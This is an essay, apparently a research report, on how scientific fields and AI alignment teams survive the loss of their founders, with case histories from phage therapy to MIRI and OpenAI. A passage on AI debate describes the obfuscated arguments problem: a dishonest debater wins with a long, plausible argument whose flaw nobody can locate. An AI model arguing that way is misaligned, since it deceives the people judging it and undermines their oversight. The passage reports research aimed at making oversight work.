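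A field that teaches mainly through personal contact can unintentionally shut people out. The student in Pennsylvania could read Dyson's rules as well as anyone but lived too far from the people who could teach their use in person. Such barriers may be one reason newcomers tend to stay out of tight-knit fields even after a leading scientist has died.

Visiting posts make a field more open, but somebody has to decide who gets them and what the visitors may work on. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of the Institute for Advanced Study, had taken the job on condition that he could bring in more young theorists on temporary posts. But he was sceptical of the diagrams at first, and according to Bettencourt and colleagues, he blocked Dyson's efforts to win over the others for several weeks, until Bethe intervened. During those weeks, one person's opinion held back the diagrams at the place from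 which most American users would eventually learn them, directly or at second hand.

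## How institutions keep a field going after its founders

Apprentices need somewhere to work and somebody to pay them, and a field that loses its founder may lose both. Its survival then depends on who else can do the work, who employs them, how newcomers join, and whether anything obliges people to keep practising. Fields that lost or outgrew their founders in the twentieth century differed widely in all four respects.

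### Phage therapy after Eliava

Bacteriophages, or phages, are viruses that infect and kill bacteria. The Canadian bacteriologist Félix d'Herelle named them in 1917 and used them to treat dysentery, plague and cholera. Companies in Western Europe and the United States sold phage medicines in the 1930s. Most doctors there gave them up in the 1940s, but doctors in Soviet Georgia kept using them. *A Century of Clinical Use of Phages* attributes the Western decline to inconsistent results, poor understanding of how phages worked, and the arrival of broad-spectrum antibiotics.

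Myelnikov (2018), in *An Alternative Cure*, traces much of this survival to an institute in Tbilisi. Its founder, Giorgi Eliava, had worked with d'Herelle in Paris. The institute would cost 940,000 roubles to build, and the regional government promised 200,000. When Lavrentiy Beria, then the regional Party secretary, did not help with the rest, Eliava appealed to a member of the Politburo, and the central government approved the project in April 1936. Building began in December. A month later, at the start of Stalin's Great Terror, the police arrested Eliava, and the authorities executed him in July 1937. The accusations against him included spying for France and poisoning wells with phages.

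The builders carried on because Moscow had already approved the plans and spent a good deal of the money. Staff moved in during 1939. The new director had finished medical training only two years before being appointed, and got the job mainly because of having joined the Party in 1921. The people who understood phages held lower positions. Elena Makashvili, Eliava's assistant since the early 1920s, ran the phage department, and the surgeon Alexander Tsulukidze, who had worked with both Eliava and d'Herelle, collaborated closely with the institute. Most of the phage research the institute planned for 1939 continued work that Eliava had begun.

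Production kept their skills in use. Technicians make a phage medicine by growing phages on live bacteria of the target strain, then filtering out the bacterial remains. The Tbilisi institute had its own collection of living bacterial cultures and was the only Soviet microbiology institute with a dedicated phage department. Tsulukidze's team treated infected wounds during the war with Finland in 1939–40, and the institute then began mass-producing phages against dysentery. Antibiotics reduced demand after the Second World War, but the institute kept making phages for dysentery, bowel infections and wounds. In 1953 it persuaded the health ministry to put it in charge of phage production standards and treatment methods across the Soviet Union.

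Ukraine had seemed at least as likely as Tbilisi to become the centre of this work. In Kharkov, Moisei Mel'nyk's team had been testing phages on dysentery patients since 1929. Hnat Ruchko, a former colleague who ran an institute in Kiev, organised a conference on phages and microbes in 1936 that drew 301 delegates. The authorities executed both men in 1937, and the work slowed. But the Ukrainian institutes also had to evacuate their staff before the German occupation, while Tbilisi was not occupied, so the comparison only suggests that Tbilisi's new building and dedicated department kept its work going.

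The survival of a treatment does not show that it works, either. In Mel'nyk's trials, 55 per cent of the phage patients left hospital within four days, against 19 per cent of those who received no phages, but these figures came from pooled reports by doctors at many small hospitals. An American review in 1941 found no consistent evidence in favour of phages, and a 31-volume Soviet history of wartime medicine called their results against dysentery disappointing. The Tbilisi group had little contact with its Western critics during the Cold War, which helped it keep its skills but may also have left some of its mistakes uncorrected.

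Antibiotic resistance has since revived Western interest, and researchers who look to Tbilisi can study a treatment that several hospitals there use as standard. *Bacteriophages for Chronic Wound Treatment* notes that the absence of side effects has supported the case for its safety. It also describes a comparison of two commercial phage mixtures for infected wounds, one Georgian and one Russian. Both were called Pyophage but contained substantially different types of phage, so a newcomer couldn't tell from the name how to make the mixture. The law also requires such mixtures to be retested every six months against troublesome strains, so somebody has to stay in practice.

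The institute's written history is much patchier. Officials removed Eliava's name, even from the architect's plans, and people only began to mention it again in the late 1960s. Myelnikov found that whatever memory of Eliava the staff kept did not survive in written records. Accounts even differ on the founding date. *A Century of Clinical Use of Phages* gives 1923, while Myelnikov's archival sources show that the government authorised the institute in 1935 and it opened in 1939. The earlier date may belong to the older bacteriological institute that the institute absorbed.

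### Soviet genetics under other names

From August 1948, Soviet geneticists, unlike the Tbilisi staff, could not say openly what they were working on. The state banned their subject that month in favour of the doctrine of Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who had Stalin's support. Lysenko denied that genes exist and claimed that farmers could permanently change plants by "retraining" them.

Soviet genetics lost its leader when the police arrested Nikolai Vavilov in 1940. He died in prison in 1943. Vavilov had headed both the country's main institute of plant science and the Academy of Sciences' Institute of Genetics. Both institutes had successors ready, and this made matters worse. *Lysenkoism Against Genetics* (Borinskaya, Ermolaev and Kolchinsky, 2019) recounts that Lysenko took over the Institute of Genetics himself. The plant institute went to Iohann Eichfeld, a former student of Vavilov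 who had switched to Lysenko's side and dismissed virtually all of Vavilov's followers.

After the ban on genetics, 127 teachers, 66 of them professors, lost their jobs in the autumn of 1948 alone. Officials destroyed textbooks and also living mutant strains, which are harder to replace and which geneticists need to continue their experiments.

Some of those who could still do genetics had institutional protection or disguised their work. Vavilov's brother Sergei, a physicist and president of the Academy of Sciences, publicly endorsed Lysenko's ideas but called the whole affair "sad and shameful" in his diary. In return for his endorsement, he could handle dismissals internally, and the Academy lost fewer people than the universities did. Plant breeders misdescribed their methods. Pavel Luk'ianenko, another of Vavilov's students, had used genetics to produce a high-yielding wheat that resisted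 rust, a fungal disease, but told the 1948 meeting that the work followed Lysenko's school. In Eastern Europe, according to *Recorded interviews with human and medical geneticists*, scientists learned to disguise genetics as radiation biology or research on microbes, while doctors classed it as paediatrics or pathology.

Physicists could better protect geneticists because the state needed physicists for nuclear weapons. In 1955 more than 300 scientists, including the physicists Lev Landau and Igor Tamm and leaders of the nuclear and space programmes, signed a letter demanding an end to Lysenko's dominance. Over the next two years, the Academy's physics institutes set up genetics laboratories, and a new Institute of Cytology and Genetics opened in Novosibirsk.

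Teaching took longer to recover. Leningrad University began rehiring dismissed biologists in 1953 and resumed genetics lectures in 1955, but the first new textbook did not appear until 1963. Genetics returned to the general curriculum only after Nikita Khrushchev, who had also supported Lysenko, fell from power in 1964. By then, someone who had entered university in 1948 could have been supervising doctoral students without ever having taken a genetics course.

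The field recovered, but it is hard to say how fully. *Recorded interviews with human and medical geneticists* notes that historians have yet to analyse the full effect on human and medical genetics. *Human genetics in troubled times and places* describes how the authorities suppressed criticism of the period until about 1990. When the radiation geneticist Zhores Medvedev wrote a history of the affair, they confined him to a psychiatric hospital and then expelled him from the country. Soviet geneticists also had an advantage that a small field would lack, because genetics had continued to develop abroad and they could learn from foreign colleagues what they had missed.

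Secure posts and a supply of students can evidently keep a false doctrine going about as well as a sound one. After 1964, Lysenko's followers still ran the agricultural academy and many university departments, where they trained new supporters. Pavel Lobanov, who had chaired the 1948 meeting, was the academy's president from 1965 to 1978.

### The phage group's summer course

In the United States, a small group of scientists put phages to a second use, studying how genes work. A single phage that infects a bacterium produces some 200 new ones within half an hour, so experiments are quick. Max Delbrück, a German physicist who had turned to biology, led the group.

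According to *Max Ludwig Henning Delbrück*, a memoir published by the National Academy of Sciences, most researchers at first used phages and bacteria they had isolated themselves, so nobody could compare results. In 1944 Delbrück negotiated a "phage treaty", under which the group would concentrate on seven phages that all infect the same strain of bacteria. The treaty prevented the kind of difference in materials that later defeated Bissell's collaborators.

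Delbrück's other problem was a shortage of students. He solved it with a summer course at Cold Spring Harbor, a laboratory near New York, which began in 1945 and ran every year for 26 years. Applicants to the first course had to pass a test in multiplying and dividing large numbers, because Delbrück wanted biology to become more quantitative. More than 400 people took the course. Of the about 130 who attended in the first ten years, at least 30, or nearly a quarter, became recognised specialists in phages or bacterial genetics. That is a high proportion for a summer course, though some of them would probably have become specialists anyway.

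The course also brought in people from outside the field's existing circle. In an oral history, Lark (2015) recalled going there on the advice of the physicist Leo Szilard, who had taken the course in 1947. Lark asked for work to cover the tuition and was told there were no jobs, but the organiser, Mark Adams, accepted the application. Unlike most students of Feynman's diagrams, a student in Lark's position didn't need to live near a member of the group.

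Delbrück was the phage course's main instructor for only its first three years. Adams took the course in its second year and then taught it nearly every summer, according to the foreword to his book on phages. In the early 1950s Delbrück became interested in how a fungus called *Phycomyces* responds to light, and the phage course continued without him. By the mid-1970s it had developed into a course on advanced bacterial genetics, as Johnston writes in *Celebrating 60 Years of the Cold Spring Harbor Phage Course*. The laboratory now offers 30 advanced courses, according to *Ten Years of the Synthetic Biology Summer Course at Cold Spring Harbor*.

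Delbrück tried a similar approach with the fungus. From 1965 he organised eight workshops over twelve years, also at Cold Spring Harbor, which attracted more than 100 people. *Max Ludwig Henning Delbrück* records that he led or took part in every one, and he had no successor like Adams. The fungus may also have been a less rewarding subject, so the lack of a successor may not explain the whole difference.

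In *The development of a scientific specialty* (1972), the sociologist Nicholas Mullins used the phage group to work out how a few like-minded people become an established field. He distinguished four stages by looking at who discussed research with whom, who wrote papers together, who trained whom and who shared a laboratory.

| Stage | How people are connected |
|---|---|
| Paradigm group | Two or more scientists come to see a problem in the same new way, perhaps without knowing each other |
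| Network | Pairs and threes communicate regularly and begin to recruit, but the pattern keeps changing |
| Cluster | Several established researchers and their students gather at one or a few institutions and see themselves as a group |
| Specialty | Institutions regularly train and recruit people for posts that belong to the field |

Most groups never reach the final stage. Those that haven't reached it depend on personal contacts and remain vulnerable. When a group does succeed, its students take jobs elsewhere and its sense of community fades.

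Mullins found high turnover in the phage group throughout, even among its earliest members, and more than 40 per cent of members had come from physics. The group survived because the summer course allowed it to replace people quickly.

Harvey (2012), in *Social Research Glossary*, objects that people recognised the phage group as a group only in retrospect, so Mullins chose whom to include already knowing the outcome. Harvey adds that the model barely covers whether the group's ideas were any good and doesn't explain why some groups get money and others don't. Harvey also thinks Mullins got much of the history wrong when he later applied the model to sociologists in Chicago. The stages are probably best treated as a description of one successful field, with a plausible account of why the last step matters.

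### Gravitational waves after Drever

The phage group could work with ordinary laboratory equipment, but its way of organising would not have been enough to build a gravitational-wave observatory. Gravitational waves are tiny ripples in space produced by events such as black hole collisions. The Laser Interferometer Gravitational-Wave Observatory (LIGO) detects them by comparing laser light that has travelled along two very long arms. The sapphire measurements in Glasgow were for the mirrors of detectors like this.

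LIGO grew out of the work of three physicists, Rainer Weiss, Kip Thorne and Ronald Drever. Drever was the most inventive instrument builder of the three. He suggested using optical cavities, in which light bounces back and forth many times in each arm, and devised ways to recycle unused light and to tune the detector to different kinds of wave. Caltech, where he was a professor, notes that researchers tested these inventions on prototypes whose development he had led there and in Glasgow.

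Drever also often clashed with Weiss over technical decisions, according to Physics Today's *Ronald Drever*, and his intuitive style did not suit the project's director, Rochus Vogt, who preferred careful analysis. In 1992 the project forced Drever out, and Caltech gave him a separate laboratory. Two years later Barry Barish, a particle physicist, replaced Vogt. Construction began that year and took eight years. LIGO started collecting data in 2002 and made the first direct detection of gravitational waves in 2015.

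Barish also opened the project to outsiders through the LIGO Scientific Collaboration and invited Drever back as a member. The collaboration had close to 1,000 members worldwide by 2017, so far more people could learn to analyse the data and improve the detectors than the three founders could have taught. Weiss later said that Drever's insights had helped in the early stages, but that building and running the instrument mainly required thorough engineering and careful analysis.

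The project kept Drever's techniques because colleagues at two universities had already worked with them on the prototypes, and LIGO uses variants of them today. It is much harder to know whether the project lost ideas he would have had later. The studies of scientists who died suddenly suggest that collaborators miss a leading colleague's ideas more than their labour, but nobody can say what Drever would have proposed during construction, or whether the project would have succeeded under its original leadership. LIGO also kept Weiss and Thorne, so this case shows that a field can survive the removal of one founder, which is easier than surviving the loss of all.

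### Why cybernetics dispersed

Cybernetics had more famous founders than any of these fields. It is the study of control and communication in animals, machines and societies, and it took shape at a series of conferences in New York between 1946 and 1953. The mathematicians Norbert Wiener and John von Neumann and the anthropologist Margaret Mead took part. Yet few American universities created programmes in it, and those usually closed when their founders retired or died (Umpleby, 2008, *A Short History of Cybernetics in the United States*).

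Stuart Umpleby trained at the field's leading American centre, the Biological Computer Laboratory at the University of Illinois, which the physicist Heinz von Foerster founded in 1958. The laboratory was productive but financially fragile. According to Müller's *The End of the Biological Computer Laboratory*, the university paid only a fraction of the laboratory's costs, and even the secretary's salary came from research grants. Much of the money came from an Air Force office whose information directorate closed around 1970, and the officials who had supported the laboratory lost their positions. At about the same time, Congress restricted military funding to research with a military purpose.

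Von Foerster spent the next few years writing proposals, including a 1972 request for $917,841 over four years and a 1973 request for $16,000. By August 1972 the laboratory had one employee left, and he was paying its expenses himself. He also hurried his students through their doctorates and helped them find jobs because he knew he might soon be unable to support them. When he told the head of department he was going to retire, he heard what he took to be a sigh of relief. The laboratory closed when he retired in the mid-1970s, and nobody was available to succeed him. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which closed in 2024, was also a small unit inside a larger university faculty.

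The laboratory's former students tried to stay in touch. In the late 1970s a government grant paid for them and other researchers to hold discussions by email and computer conference, which was very unusual at the time. When the grant ran out, their universities would not pay the communication charges. The American Society for Cybernetics usually had fewer than 400 members. In 1987 it decided to concentrate on von Foerster's version of the subject, which studies observers as part of the systems they observe, and membership fell to about 100.

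Most of the field's ideas moved into other fields. Wiener's work on control became part of electrical engineering, and von Neumann's and Alan Turing's work on computation went into computer science and artificial intelligence. Other parts went to family therapy and the social sciences. But nobody had the job of keeping the parts together, and Umpleby thinks that later researchers have reinvented some of the key ideas as a result. His example is the study of complex systems at the Santa Fe Institute, whose writers rarely refer to cybernetics. A missing written record can't explain this, because a colleague had put the Illinois laboratory's publications on microfiche in 1976.

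A lack of posts may not explain all of this. Ronald Kline's history *The Cybernetics Moment* offers a different explanation. As *A Coming of (Information) Age Story* in Issues in Science and Technology summarises it, cybernetics suffered from being too many things at once, including a field of study, a philosophy and a fad. *Reviews of Recent Publications* (2019), another review, adds that the founders wanted a universal discipline but could not agree on its content. Umpleby concedes that cyberneticians never agreed on fundamentals. Without that agreement, a department would have had trouble deciding what to teach.

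Lack of money and disagreement probably reinforced each other. Müller blames the Illinois laboratory's decline on lack of funding alone, and a review of Kline's book in Technology and Society stresses how much grants mattered to whether new disciplines formed. But researchers who agreed on their field's core would have found it easier to ask for permanent posts. Even those posts would not have guaranteed the field's survival. Britain had at least one undergraduate degree in cybernetics until recently, when a review at the University of Reading recommended closing it to new students from 2016.

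### Practices that recur

The surviving fields tended to have several centres, paid posts, a regular way to train newcomers, a routine use for their techniques, and someone who could succeed the founder. None had all five without qualification.

| Field | Centres | Posts | Training | Routine use | Successor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phage therapy | Many before the war, mainly Tbilisi later | State institute | Mostly on the job | Medicines for hospitals | Eliava's assistant |
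| Soviet genetics | Many, including those abroad | Often under another subject's name | No open teaching from 1948 to the mid-1950s | Plant breeding | Opponents of genetics |
| Phage group | Several universities and Cold Spring Harbor | Universities and research institutes | Yearly course | Standard phages for genetic experiments | A former student of the course |
| Gravitational waves | Several universities in the United States and abroad | Universities and the project itself | Mostly in university groups | Running the detectors | A manager from another field |
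| Cybernetics | A few, loosely connected | Often short-term grants | Degree programmes that closed with their founders | Mostly in other fields | Usually none |

These are rough judgments about very few cases, whose outcomes are already known, and people mostly remember the fields that survived. Suppose that 100 small fields lose their founders, that 80 of them have a regular course, and that a quarter of the fields survive both among those with a course and among those without one. A historian who studied only the 25 survivors would find that 20 had a course and might easily conclude that courses save fields, although in this example they make no difference.

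These practices can also result from a field's success rather than cause it. A field that is making discoveries can more easily attract students, fill a yearly course and persuade universities to create posts. The phage group's practices and its success probably reinforced each other.

Comparisons between similar cases are more informative. Tbilisi and the Ukrainian institutes worked on the same treatment under the same government and lost their leaders in the same year. Delbrück founded both the phage course and the fungus workshops, in the same place and with a similar format. In both comparisons, someone other than the founder was already doing the work that lasted. But the German occupation and the difference between phages and a fungus could also explain the outcomes, so these two comparisons can't establish the cause.

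The case for routine use is stronger because the evidence from Fogbank and the ambulance crews supports it too. The calculation about research lineages also supports having several centres, but they need separate funders, as American cyberneticians found when military money became harder to get.

Naming a successor is the least reliable of the five practices because it depends so much on who chooses. Vavilov's successors at his institutes dismantled his work, and professorships in invariant theory often went to mathematicians with other interests. In Tbilisi, the government chose a director who knew little about phages. That choice did limited harm because Makashvili had been doing the work for about fifteen years and still had a department to do it in.

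## What happened when alignment teams lost their founders

Alignment teams have broken up often enough in recent years that people worry about losing what those teams knew. But a team can also stop because its managers judged the research unpromising, or its work may continue inside a company that publishes little of it. The clearest sign of lost knowledge would be someone trying and failing to do the team's work, as happened with Fogbank. No alignment organisation seems to have reported such a failure, so claims of lost knowledge rest mostly on the departures themselves.

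| Outcome | Case | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Moved with its people | Research on AI debate | Geoffrey Irving took it from OpenAI to DeepMind, the British government and a new nonprofit |
| Dispersed | MIRI's agent foundations team | MIRI parted with the team in mid-2024 |
| Institution closed | Future of Humanity Institute | Oxford closed it in April 2024 |
| Reorganised repeatedly | OpenAI's safety teams | The leaders of the Superalignment team left in May 2024, and another team ended in 2026 |
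| Continued under new leaders | Alignment Research Center, AI Objectives Institute | One founder joined the American government in 2024, and the other died in 2022 |

### Debate moved with Geoffrey Irving

In debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question while a weaker judge, such as a person, decides who is right. The hope is that lies are harder to defend than the truth, so the judge can reach a right answer it couldn't work out alone. Irving proposed the method at OpenAI in 2018 with Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei.

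At OpenAI, Irving hired Beth Barnes, who tested the idea on people. As Irving told 80,000 Hours, her debaters argued about physics problems in front of a judge who didn't know the answers. Barnes kept finding ways for a dishonest debater to win and changing the rules to block them, until she found one she couldn't block. The dishonest debater could build a long, complicated argument that sounded right, and neither side could say where the mistake was. If the honest debater complained that the argument was mush, the other could reply that anyone who knew of a flaw should be able to point to it.

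This is the obfuscated arguments problem, and Irving says nobody has a good solution. He thinks it could also affect other kinds of scalable oversight, in which AI systems help people supervise stronger ones. Barnes discovered the problem by experiment, but it is easy to state as a mathematical model, so this part of the work no longer depends on anyone who was there.

Irving left OpenAI for DeepMind in 2019. In *Why I joined AISI*, he recalls leading OpenAI's Reflection team and then DeepMind's Scalable Alignment team. Both companies continued related work after he left. OpenAI trained models to criticise other models' answers, and DeepMind published new experiments on debate in 2024. Researchers at New York University also ran debates between people. None of this suggests that OpenAI or DeepMind lost the ability to study debate when Irving left.

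The mathematical side of the research is different. Irving told 80,000 Hours that AI companies do hardly any alignment theory because experiments have worked so well for them. If he is right, companies are probably not continuing the work on proofs about debate privately. But he left DeepMind at the end of 2023, so his knowledge may be out of date, and he is not neutral because he is now raising money for a rival approach.

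Irving joined the UK's AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, in April 2024 and later became its chief scientist. He had thought of the move as setting aside technical safety research to advise on policy, and now considers that a mistake. In *Reflections on AISI* (2026), he estimates that by the end only about 20 per cent of his technical advising was on alignment, and the rest was spread across most of the institute's research teams. Colleagues on the alignment team therefore probably did much of the daily work on debate.

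Irving left for family reasons, to move back to California. In June 2026, he and two members of the alignment team, Jacob Pfau and Alex Holness-Tofts, co-founded a nonprofit first called Sequent and now Resolution. Its other four founders came from Timaeus, a research group that applies a branch of mathematics called singular learning theory to alignment. One of them, Daniel Murfet, had earlier given up a tenured post in pure mathematics for this work. More researchers from both groups were due to follow.

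It is harder to tell what Britain's AI Security Institute has kept. Irving still advises it. In October 2026 it was advertising one post in its alignment team, to lead work on the risks of AI agents, and inviting people to express interest in becoming research directors. UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026) reports that it had also appointed a new director, the government adviser Henry de Zoete, but that is a different job from Irving's. The institute has lost senior researchers, who Irving says are much harder for it to hire than talented junior ones.

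The alignment team had also run a £30 million funding programme for outside researchers. The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* describes grants of up to £1 million and states that a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, though the institute expects to fund academics in other ways. Too few people may remain to run another programme, or such a large round of grants may simply take time to spend. The grants have paid people elsewhere to learn some of the same methods, and they keep those skills when the institute's staff leave.

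### One employer and one funder

Resolution aims to have 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years. Its founders expect superintelligent AI within a few years and argue that separate groups would exchange ideas too slowly. If two groups compared notes every six months, they would do it only six times in three years. The founders also expect partial successes in one area to fill gaps in another. For example, a proof may show that honest debate is the best strategy for both AI systems, but the proof is of little use if ordinary training never leads them to that strategy. Learning theory might show whether it would.

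The inventors who moved to a new firm together after a bankruptcy did better, which gives some support for moving this way. The institute's debate researchers can keep working with people who know how they think, and the new organisation has money to hire more.

But it also puts many of the few people who can do this research under one employer. Resolution's only initial funder, Coefficient Giving, has granted it $160 million, of which $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing the work needs. As with MIRI, a single decision could affect everyone at once, even with several research areas in the organisation.

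The founders have tried to limit some of these dangers. Research directors will have a lot of freedom over hiring and the direction of their own areas, and part of the grant is for research elsewhere. The founders also plan to publish openly and find other funders. They admit that they may worsen the shortage of experienced people who could found other organisations. They don't plan to hire researchers who still need a lot of mentoring, so others will have to do most of the training of successors.

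### MIRI's agent foundations team

MIRI's leaders stopped funding its agent foundations team because they no longer expected the research to help in time. MIRI explained in its June 2024 newsletter that Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had set up the team, had become increasingly pessimistic as AI advanced. MIRI considered giving the team a new focus or hosting it as an independent group with its own funding, but decided to part with it. By then MIRI was putting most of its effort into persuading governments and the public to halt the development of more powerful AI.

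MIRI stopped supporting agent foundations partly because the research looked unpromising, though its leaders thought the work was too slow rather than wrong. In the comments under the newsletter, a defender of the decision said the leaders didn't have enough hope in agent foundations to keep supporting it themselves, although he considered its existence a net benefit. A current MIRI employee, speaking personally, later called the team a "slam dunk" for its time and said many of its ideas had become basic to discussions of agency.

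Some people who know the subject disagree. In the comments on *What Just Happened*, a retrospective on the alignment field, an early contributor to agent foundations called the speciality "an extremely fun field" with little connection to the AI systems companies are now building. Another commenter doubted that anything as complicated as intelligence could have a simple theory like those in physics. Someone replied that people could have said the same about motion before Newton or about life before Darwin, and that few researchers have seriously tried to find one. If the sceptics are right, losing the speciality would do little harm to alignment, although it would still be a loss to mathematics and philosophy.

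Abram Demski, a member of the team, described the immediate effects in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024). The discussions that led to the closure, and then grant applications and a job search, had taken much of his research time in the first half of the year. In August he had been out of work for over a month, had no grant yet, and was asking readers to support him by subscription. Several people inside and outside MIRI had told him to carry on with roughly the same research.

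Demski works on what he calls tiling agents. He studies when an AI system that can rewrite itself or build a successor will preserve the properties that make it safe. He thinks the main difficulty is trust, since the system can't predict in detail what something at least as intelligent as itself will do. He hopes the same mathematics will show when people can justifiably trust AI.

By January 2026, according to his *Understanding Trust Project Update*, he had funding for 2025 and 2026 and was seeking more for 2027. He had taken on four mentees in spring 2025, and two of them became co-authors of a paper. That paper treated an agent's self-modifying actions as a separate category with certain, known effects. A second paper dropped this assumption and gave every action some chance of disrupting the agent's reasoning. Successors can build on a sequence like this more easily than on a finished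 theory, because it shows which assumption the author thought was weakest.

Demski had also recorded most of the project's meetings to explain the research to others. But he disliked listening to himself and put off the editing, so only two videos were online at the time of the update, with more to follow.

Sam Eisenstat, whose ideas Demski's newer work relies on, is still producing results too. His theory of condensation concerns how a mind might organise information into concepts. *Condensation and Relevance*, a post by Demski that grew out of conversations with Eisenstat, explains that ordinary compression saves space by mixing everything together, whereas condensation sorts information so that most questions can be answered from a small part of it. In a September 2026 talk, *Concepts, information, and objectivity*, Eisenstat presented a theorem that two models of the same data must organise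 it in approximately the same way if they meet certain conditions. This may help explain why different AI systems often arrive at similar concepts.

The speciality has therefore dispersed without disappearing. Demski now works at AFFINE, an organisation that runs alignment seminars, according to MATS's *Abram Demski*. Manifund's *One Month to Study, Explain, and Try to Solve Superintelligence Alignment* mentions that another former MIRI researcher, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, mentored one of the organisers of a planned month-long programme. Iliad's *Agent Foundations 2026 at CMU* announced the third conference in a series on the subject, for about 35 people. All this evidence suggests that the field has not lost skill so far. It has more clearly lost secure employment, since people who might have had a salary from MIRI now depend on grants that last a year or two.

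### Keeping people in practice

Before MIRI closed the team, one argument for continuing some technical work was that it would keep people in practice. If someone had an idea that suddenly made alignment look solvable, other people would have to turn it quickly into mathematics, then a design, then working code. An organisation whose researchers had all moved to other work might take too long to do this, even if its old papers were still available.

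Practice would waste money if it were only busywork. But agent foundations still had plenty of open problems, such as how to get usable answers from its theories of decision-making in even simple games, so researchers could keep up their skills while doing work with some value of its own. The evidence on organisational forgetting also favours this kind of practice over an occasional refresher course, although nobody has measured how quickly mathematicians forget a method they no longer use.

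MIRI's own strategy strengthens the argument. One commenter on the MIRI newsletter pointed out that a pause in AI development is valuable because people can use the extra time, and asked why MIRI wouldn't sponsor research on the problems it thought people would need to solve. The defender of the decision replied that MIRI still sponsored some alignment research and expected to sponsor more.

MIRI did not necessarily have to keep this team. Another commenter had drafted an open letter against the closure because he wanted agent foundations to be ready if AI could soon speed up research. After talking to the team, he decided that it would be better off raising its own money and setting its own agenda than working for an organisation that had little hope for it. He was trying to help most of the members set up an organisation, but they had not agreed on a leader or a research plan. That may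 explain why they ended up working separately. This arrangement keeps each person's skills in use but makes it easier for one of them to drop out unnoticed.

### Research that nobody outside could see

What MIRI may have lost is much harder to check, because some years ago it began keeping its research private by default to avoid speeding up the development of dangerous AI. Demski writes in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that secrecy slowed the work considerably by depriving it of the feedback that public research gets, although others at MIRI disagreed.

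Secrecy also makes it hard to learn from failure. The MIRI employee who praised the agent foundations team also described an ambitious research push in 2020 and 2021 that involved many people and produced essentially nothing, though he still thought it had been the right bet. A written account of what the participants tried and where it went wrong could help others avoid repeating the failure. If they never wrote one, others can learn this only by asking participants who still remember it.

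### The Future of Humanity Institute

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. It brought together philosophers, mathematicians and others to study threats to humanity's future, and its books and papers shaped much of the early discussion of AI risk. The Faculty of Philosophy, which housed it, froze the institute's hiring and fundraising in 2020. In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024.

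Anders Sandberg, one of the Future of Humanity Institute's longest-serving researchers, wrote its final report. He thought the institute had invested too little in its relationship with the university and had several times misjudged how other parts of Oxford would react to what it said. He also thought it had outgrown its informal way of working without finding a good replacement. These problems mostly concern how the institute was run, which suggests that it failed as an organisation while its researchers still had plenty to work on.

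The long freeze gave people time to leave. The institute's AI governance group had already become an independent organisation, the Centre for the Governance of AI, in 2021. Other researchers found posts elsewhere in Oxford or abroad, and Bostrom set up a small research organisation of his own. They continued their research in these places, and there is no sign that anyone has forgotten how to do the work. It is unclear whether several separate groups can have the conversations that one unusual institute had, and publication counts would be a poor measure of this.

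### OpenAI's safety teams

OpenAI launched its Superalignment team in July 2023 to work out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, quit within a year, as Gizmodo's *OpenAI Staffers Responsible for Safety Are Jumping Ship* reported, and the company disbanded the team. MIRI's newsletter quotes Leike's complaint that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and adds that the team had struggled to get enough computing power.

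The team's best-known paper was about weak-to-strong generalisation. The researchers trained a strong model on answers from a weaker one and found that it often outperformed the weaker one. This setup resembles the problem of supervising AI more capable than its supervisors. Leike moved to Anthropic to lead a team working on this and related questions, while Sutskever founded a company, Safe Superintelligence. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who had taken over the alignment work there, also left for Anthropic in August 2024. According to a former researcher interviewed in *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024), nearly half of OpenAI's staff working on the safety of highly capable AI had left by then.

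The field doesn't seem to have lost this line of research. According to Irving, OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind all plan to use some version of scalable oversight, train their models to have good character, and monitor them closely. Leike's complaint about computing power also suggests that OpenAI gave the team too low a priority, not that its methods had failed.

OpenAI itself is harder to judge. More than half of the staff in Goldman's report had stayed, and the company could hire others, much as the German engineering firms replaced most of their inventors. But two leaders left, and the person who took over left within months. Those departures must have interrupted some projects, and outsiders can't see which ones resumed.

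For a time, OpenAI also gave former employees a strong reason not to say publicly why a project had gone badly. According to reporting by the journalist Kelsey Piper, summarised in MIRI's newsletter, people who left faced an indefinite ban on criticising the company, or even revealing that the ban existed, and could lose shares they had already earned if they broke it. OpenAI later told them it would not enforce these agreements.

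In early 2026, OpenAI disbanded another team, which it had created in 2024 to promote its mission of making advanced AI benefit everyone. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that the team's seven employees had moved to other teams and that its leader, Joshua Achiam, would become the company's "chief futurist". The closure is weak evidence of any loss of research skill, because the team's task was rather different from developing alignment techniques and its staff stayed at the company.

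### Two organisations that carried on

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) continued its main line of theoretical research after its founder, Paul Christiano, left. Christiano started ARC in 2021 after leaving OpenAI and became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute in 2024. Jacob Hilton now leads the research. ARC studies heuristic arguments, which explain a model's behavior less rigorously than a proof would. These arguments might be used to estimate how likely a model is to do something very rare and dangerous.

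In 2026, Resolution's founders described ARC as an excellent, expanding institution and noted that research on heuristic arguments has been producing conjectures in complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are for computers to solve. These conjectures probably make the work easier to continue, because a mathematician can attack a precise conjecture without having met Christiano, though choosing the next one still takes judgment. ARC had also separated from its other main activity, testing AI models, before he left. In 2023 the testing group became an independent organisation, METR, under Beth Barnes, who had moved from working on debate to lead it.

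Peter Eckersley's death in September 2022 was a more severe test. Eckersley, a computer scientist who had helped create the free internet security service Let's Encrypt, had recently founded the AI Objectives Institute to study how AI and other powerful systems, including markets, could serve people's real goals. His colleagues kept the institute going and became best known for Talk to the City, software that uses AI to summarise the opinions of large groups.

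The institute's survival doesn't mean that its founder's ideas survived. A tool for public consultation fits Eckersley's aims, but he might have taken the research in a quite different direction, which his successors could hardly have known. The institute was also so new that he had little time to train anyone in his way of working. There is no evidence, however, that a technique was lost when he died.

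### How departures change a team's judgment

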